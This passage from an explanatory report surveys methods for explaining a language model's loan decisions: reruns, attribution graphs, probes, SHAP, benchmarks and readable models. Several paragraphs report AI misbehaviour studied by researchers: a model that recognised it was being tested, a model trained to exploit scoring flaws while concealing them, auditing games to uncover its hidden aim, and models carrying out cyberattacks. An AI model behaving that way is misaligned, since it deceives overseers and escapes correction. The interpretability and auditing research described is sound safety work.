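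A rising score could still be a useful warning that the explanation tools are behaving differently from before. The bank could instead test whether explanations are true by sampling 200 refusals, changing the factor that each letter names, and rerunning the software. If the rating moved clearly in 130 cases, the bank could report that 65 per cent of the letters named a factor that affected the rating. It would need to try the combined changes described above on the other 70 before calling their explanations false.

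## Explaining an answer from the model's internal workings

An inspector's reruns can show that the postcode changed the applicant's rating, but not why. The model might have associated the district with low incomes or with news stories about fraud, and a bank would find the second association much harder to defend.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's output by examining the numbers it computes along the way. Despite the field's name, their work is closer to what COMPL-AI calls explainability, because they want a true account of how the output came about. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described the opacity of AI models as a legal barrier to using them for mortgage assessments.

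### Why a single neuron is hard to read

A language model processes text in layers. In a typical layer, a mechanism called attention moves information between positions in the text. Thousands of units called neurons then each compute a number, the activation, at every position. Researchers have tried to understand models by finding out what each neuron responds to, but they often found neurons that responded to several apparently unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

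The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each concept. A network with 100 neurons has 4,950 possible pairs, so it could in principle represent 4,950 concepts with one pair each. Every neuron would then help represent 99 concepts. If neurons 1 and 2 together represent debt, and neurons 2 and 3 represent Darwin, a researcher learns very little from activity in neuron 2 alone.

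In autumn 2026, several researchers challenged this view. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence, including some that Cammarata helped publish, and estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job if a neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. At Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata works, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, 2026) used AI agents to write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given a description, a second model could predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage. But this was an easy test, because the comparison was with random text. Passages about Utah would be a harder test for a neuron that responds to Colorado.

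Shone and Dunlap (2026) add some independent support from Anthropic's fellowship programme in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same moment about 1 per cent of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. So even if most neurons turn out to be readable, an explanation of a loan rating would still have to describe how many of them work together.

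### From features to an attribution graph

The main attempt to get around the problem uses a sparse dictionary, a second network that re-expresses the neurons' activity as a combination of "features". In the example above, it would learn that neurons 1 and 2 together mean debt, while 2 and 3 together mean Darwin. Training minimises

error in reproducing the activity + λ × penalty for active features

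where λ (lambda) sets how much accuracy the researchers will give up to keep the number of active features small. The most common type, the sparse autoencoder, reproduces the activity at one point in the network. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, instead used a transcoder, which reproduces what the neurons do with their input and so makes it easier to connect features across layers. Their largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active per token on average. Researchers name a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

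They then trace one output token back to the prompt:

1. They run the prompt through the model and record the active features.
2. They build a copy of the model in which features replace the neurons. They fix the attention at the values the original model used, and add "error nodes" for everything the dictionary failed to reproduce, so that the copy gives exactly the same output for this prompt.
3. They calculate each feature's direct contribution to every later feature by multiplying its activation by the strength of the connection. A feature with an activation of 2 and a connection of 0.3 contributes 0.6.
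4. They remove the weak links. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and costs about 20 per cent of the behaviour explained. The result is called an attribution graph.
5. They suppress or replace features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The fifth step is necessary because the graph describes the copy, which may reach the same output in a different way.

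*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the method on an unfinished sentence about "the capital of the state containing Dallas", which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes with "Austin". The model might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might first have worked out that Dallas is in Texas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin".

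The researchers then tested these links. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote naming a capital, the model produced words that were not capitals. Finally, they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas.

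This is strong evidence that the model used an intermediate step, but the graph also contains a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have used a shortcut too. For the loan applicant, a comparable result would be a path from her postcode through features for poverty to "high risk". An inspector could replace those features with ones for wealth, leave the postcode alone, and see whether the rating changed.

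### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, and even in these the mechanisms they describe account for a small fraction of what the model does.

The dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent. In a smaller model, Ameisen and colleagues replaced the neurons with features and didn't correct for errors. The resulting copy's most likely next token matched the original model's in about half of the test cases. Corrections restore the original model's output but don't explain it. In one test, somebody asked for malware in scrambled letters and the model refused. Almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

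Holding attention fixed leaves out another part of the computation. When asked which year the Second World War ended, the model chose option B, 1945. The graph traced this choice to a feature for the correct answer being "B", but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, later extended the graphs to cover attention, which partly closes this gap.

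The names of features can also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues made numerous mistakes when they used only sample passages to name features for adding two numbers. For example, they took a feature for "6 plus 9" to mean "the sum ends in 5". Addition is one of the few tasks for which they could check every case. A feature labelled "unstable income" could be misnamed in the same way, and there is no complete list of cases to check it against.

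In 2025, Anthropic estimated that this takes a few hours of human effort per prompt, even for prompts of only tens of words. A loan application with bank statements may contain thousands of words. Each graph also explains only one token, which might be enough for a rating of "high" but not for a whole refusal letter.

### Probes and input attribution

An assessor may not need a map of the whole computation. Two simpler tools answer narrower questions.

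A probe is a small classifier that estimates from a model's activations whether a particular property is present. To build one for poor districts, a researcher could collect 2,000 applications, half of them from such districts, and record the list of activations *a* at one layer. She would then fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b))

is close to 1 for the poor districts and close to 0 for the others. If the probe also works for postcodes that were not in her sample, the model's activations probably contain information about how wealthy a district is.

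The model's activations may contain the information a probe detects without the rating depending on it, so the researcher has to remove the pattern the probe relies on and see whether the rating changes. She should also check that the probe hasn't learned something related instead, such as how many people in the district rent their homes.

Input attribution scores each part of the prompt by its effect on the output. The simplest version deletes one part at a time, so it has the same weakness as single edits to the file. Suppose the software rates the applicant "high risk" in 90 per cent of runs if the file contains her postcode, her job history or both, and in 20 per cent if it contains neither. If the file contains both, deleting either one leaves the rate at 90 per cent, so each gets a score of zero.

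SHAP, one of the two methods that TRACE compares, avoids this by adding the facts in every possible order and averaging each one's effect. Whichever fact is added first raises the rate by 70 points and the second adds nothing, so each is credited with 35. With 20 facts there are more than a million combinations, so the software tests only a sample. Deleting facts, like editing them, can produce unrealistic files.

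| Tool | Access needed | What it can show about the postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Input attribution by deletion or SHAP | Ability to rerun the software | How much it affected the rating |
| Probe | Internal activations | Whether the model represents the district's wealth |
| Probe plus removal of the pattern | Ability to change activations | Whether that information affected the rating |
| Attribution graph plus interventions | Weights and a trained dictionary | Some of the steps between postcode and rating |

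For most disputes about a loan, input attribution is the best place to start. The bank can do it without the developer's help, and it gives a result in terms an applicant understands. Some faster versions, however, require access to the weights because they calculate scores from the network's gradients.

### Benchmarks for the methods

Several research groups have built benchmarks to test which of these methods work. The benchmarks score methods rather than models, so an assessor can't use them to rank models by interpretability.

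The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) has two parts. The first tests whether a method can find the components and connections a model needs for a task. The methods that did best either estimate each component's effect on the output or learn which components they can switch off. The second part tests whether a method can find where the model stores a particular intermediate value, such as the 1 carried when adding 17 and 25. The best method for this, distributed alignment search, starts from a guess about which value the model computes, then learns where to intervene to change it. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons.

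MIB covers four tasks and five models, the largest with 8 billion weights. Its second part uses tasks for which researchers can specify in advance the intermediate values of a sensible solution. Nobody can do this for judging a loan application, so a method that does well on a task like addition may still fail there.

AxBench, another benchmark from 2025, tests how well methods detect a concept in a model and steer its output towards that concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered the model better than any of the internal methods. For detection, comparing average activations with and without the concept worked better than sparse autoencoders. Researchers still dispute the steering result. Stanford's *Methodological disaster zone* cites a response whose title includes the claim that sparse autoencoders "can outperform simple baselines".

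### What the laboratories use in 2026

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had put much of its effort into sparse autoencoders, but in March 2025 it published disappointing results from using them to recognise harmful requests, including kinds that were not in the training examples. An ordinary probe did this almost perfectly, while probes built on the autoencoders' features did clearly worse on the unfamiliar requests. The team said it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

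In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues described a broader change from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to solving specific safety problems. They want researchers to choose tasks where they can measure success and try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probes or reading the model's written reasoning. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told 80,000 Hours that probes are a "really boring technique that actually work".

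In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda used Anthropic's assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example. The model often recognised that it was being tested, so its good behaviour might not have carried over to real use. Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signs of this recognition and checked whether the model behaved worse. A simple difference between two sets of activations worked better for this than features from a sparse dictionary.

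Critics of the change reply that people can rarely predict which basic research will prove useful, and that Newton or Darwin would have struggled to justify their work by its likely applications. Another reply, based on the research on neurons, is that if neurons are readable after all, the failure of sparse dictionaries is weak evidence about whether researchers can reverse-engineer a network. The Information reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Sam Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Sparse dictionaries also remain in use, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that researchers in the company's fellowship programme were still developing new versions in June 2026.

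But on 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how networks work. It now focuses more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is concern that models' written reasoning is becoming less useful for monitoring. Another is that Claude and other models have seriously misbehaved, including cyberattacks on real systems, and investigators need to know what led to it.

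An earlier experiment shows why internal evidence can be valuable. Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit known flaws in the program that scores answers during training, and penalised it for mentioning those flaws. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature in the model representing the flaws, which was active in all 100 short dialogues they tried, whatever the subject. The model tended to add an unwanted verse to poems, which the scoring program supposedly rewarded. Suppressing the feature and several related ones cut the probability of such a verse from about 48 to 12 per cent. Asking the model would not have revealed this, though the researchers already knew what they were looking for.

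Newer tools produce results that are easier to read. The "Jacobian lens", which Anthropic improved in October, lists concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that turns activations into ordinary sentences. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents this as an improvement on dictionaries and graphs, whose results "don't speak for themselves". The sentences can be clear and still be wrong, so they need the same kind of test as the reasons a model gives for its own answers.

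This work mostly concerns whether a model is dangerous or deceptive. A developer can investigate a few worrying episodes for weeks, and even a partial explanation is useful if it reveals a problem. But a bank has to explain every application it refuses, and an incomplete explanation could leave out the factor that mattered.

### Why there is no compliance test yet

The first obstacle is the lack of a known correct explanation to compare a new one with. An assessor can check an explanation of a decision tree against the tree's rules, but can check an explanation of a language model only by testing whether particular interventions have the predicted effects. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat the field's use in monitoring and auditing as unfinished work.

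Researchers can get around this by planting a rule in a model themselves. For example, they could train ten copies of an open-weight model to assess loans, make five of them penalise certain postcodes, and see whether auditors can identify those five. Anthropic held a similar exercise in 2025 with the model that exploited scoring flaws. Three of four teams discovered its hidden aim, and the team that failed was the only one without access to the weights or the training data. This approach tests whether a tool can find a planted rule, but rules that a model learns in ordinary training may be less tidy.

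The second obstacle in that exercise is that the bank, the software company and the applicant cannot examine a closed model's activations, although its developer can. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) released software that makes attribution graphs for popular open-weight models, so a bank that runs one of those could at least try the exercise. The AI Office could use its power to obtain access to a closed model, but it is unlikely to do so over a single loan.

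Even with access, explaining every answer this way would take a prohibitive amount of expert time. If a bank refuses 500 applications a month and each graph takes an expert three hours, the bank would need more than nine full-time experts. At the 2025 success rate, they would find a satisfying explanation for about 125 of the 500 applicants. AI agents may greatly reduce the time needed, as they have for describing neurons, but someone would have to check their work.

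The result may also be useless to the people who need it. A pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links. To summarize it in a sentence, a researcher has to group features, name them and leave out most of the links. Two researchers could write different sentences from the same graph, and a loan officer would have no way to judge either one.

An assessor should accept internal evidence as support for a specific claim, such as "the rating did not depend on the district's wealth", if the provider reports the interventions it tried and how often they had no effect. For a general claim that a provider can explain its model's answers, the assessor should record "no validated method" as of 2026.

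### Using a model simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that organisations should use models people can read directly for decisions about loans, bail and similar matters. She reasons that an explanation that always agreed with a complex model would make the model unnecessary, because people could use the explanation instead. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the person affected can't tell whether it is wrong in her case.

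Rudin argues that simple models are often as accurate as complex ones, or nearly so, when the data consists of meaningful facts in a table, such as income and missed payments. This weakens CERRE's objection, for such data, that simple models usually predict less accurately. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition to explain complex models trained on home-loan data. Rudin's team instead submitted a readable model that was about as accurate as the complex ones they tried.

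A readable model cannot do language tasks, such as working out from a letter that an applicant's income will stop in May. This is the usual reply to Rudin's argument, but it doesn't answer it, because most loan decisions depend on a few facts once somebody has extracted them from the documents. A bank that needs a language model to read the letter can still use a readable model to decide what a fall in income means for a €15,000 loan.

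The bank can therefore divide the work as in the earlier example, where a language model extracts figures and a decision tree applies the limits. If the model extracts eight facts from each application and gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, about 77 applications in 1,000 will contain at least one mistake, assuming the mistakes are independent. But a person can find these mistakes, because the software can show the sentence from which it took each figure, and the bank can ask the applicant to confirm all eight before it decides.

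This works only if the language model extracts facts and leaves the judgments to the readable part. A developer might instead have it rate each applicant's "stability" from 1 to 5 and feed that number into the decision tree. The rating might depend on the postcode, which would give the bank the same problem as before. The problem would be harder to see, because the tree would still be readable and the bank could truthfully write in its letter that a stability rating of 2 caused the refusal. Hiding the postcode from the language model would help, though other details, such as the name of a school, could reveal the district.

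A language model can also write the letter after the decision tree has made the decision. The software gives the model the rule that led to the refusal and the figures involved, and a separate check confirms that the letter includes both and gives no other reason. The applicant gets a readable explanation that is true because the rule produced the result.

Some tasks can't be reduced to checking facts. An employer who wants software to grade cover letters for motivation can't replace the grade with a list of facts from the letter. The employer can test whether grades change with the applicant's name or school, and have a person read the letters near the pass mark. If a rejected applicant is entitled to know why her letter got a 2, the employer should have a person grade the letters and write down the reasons.
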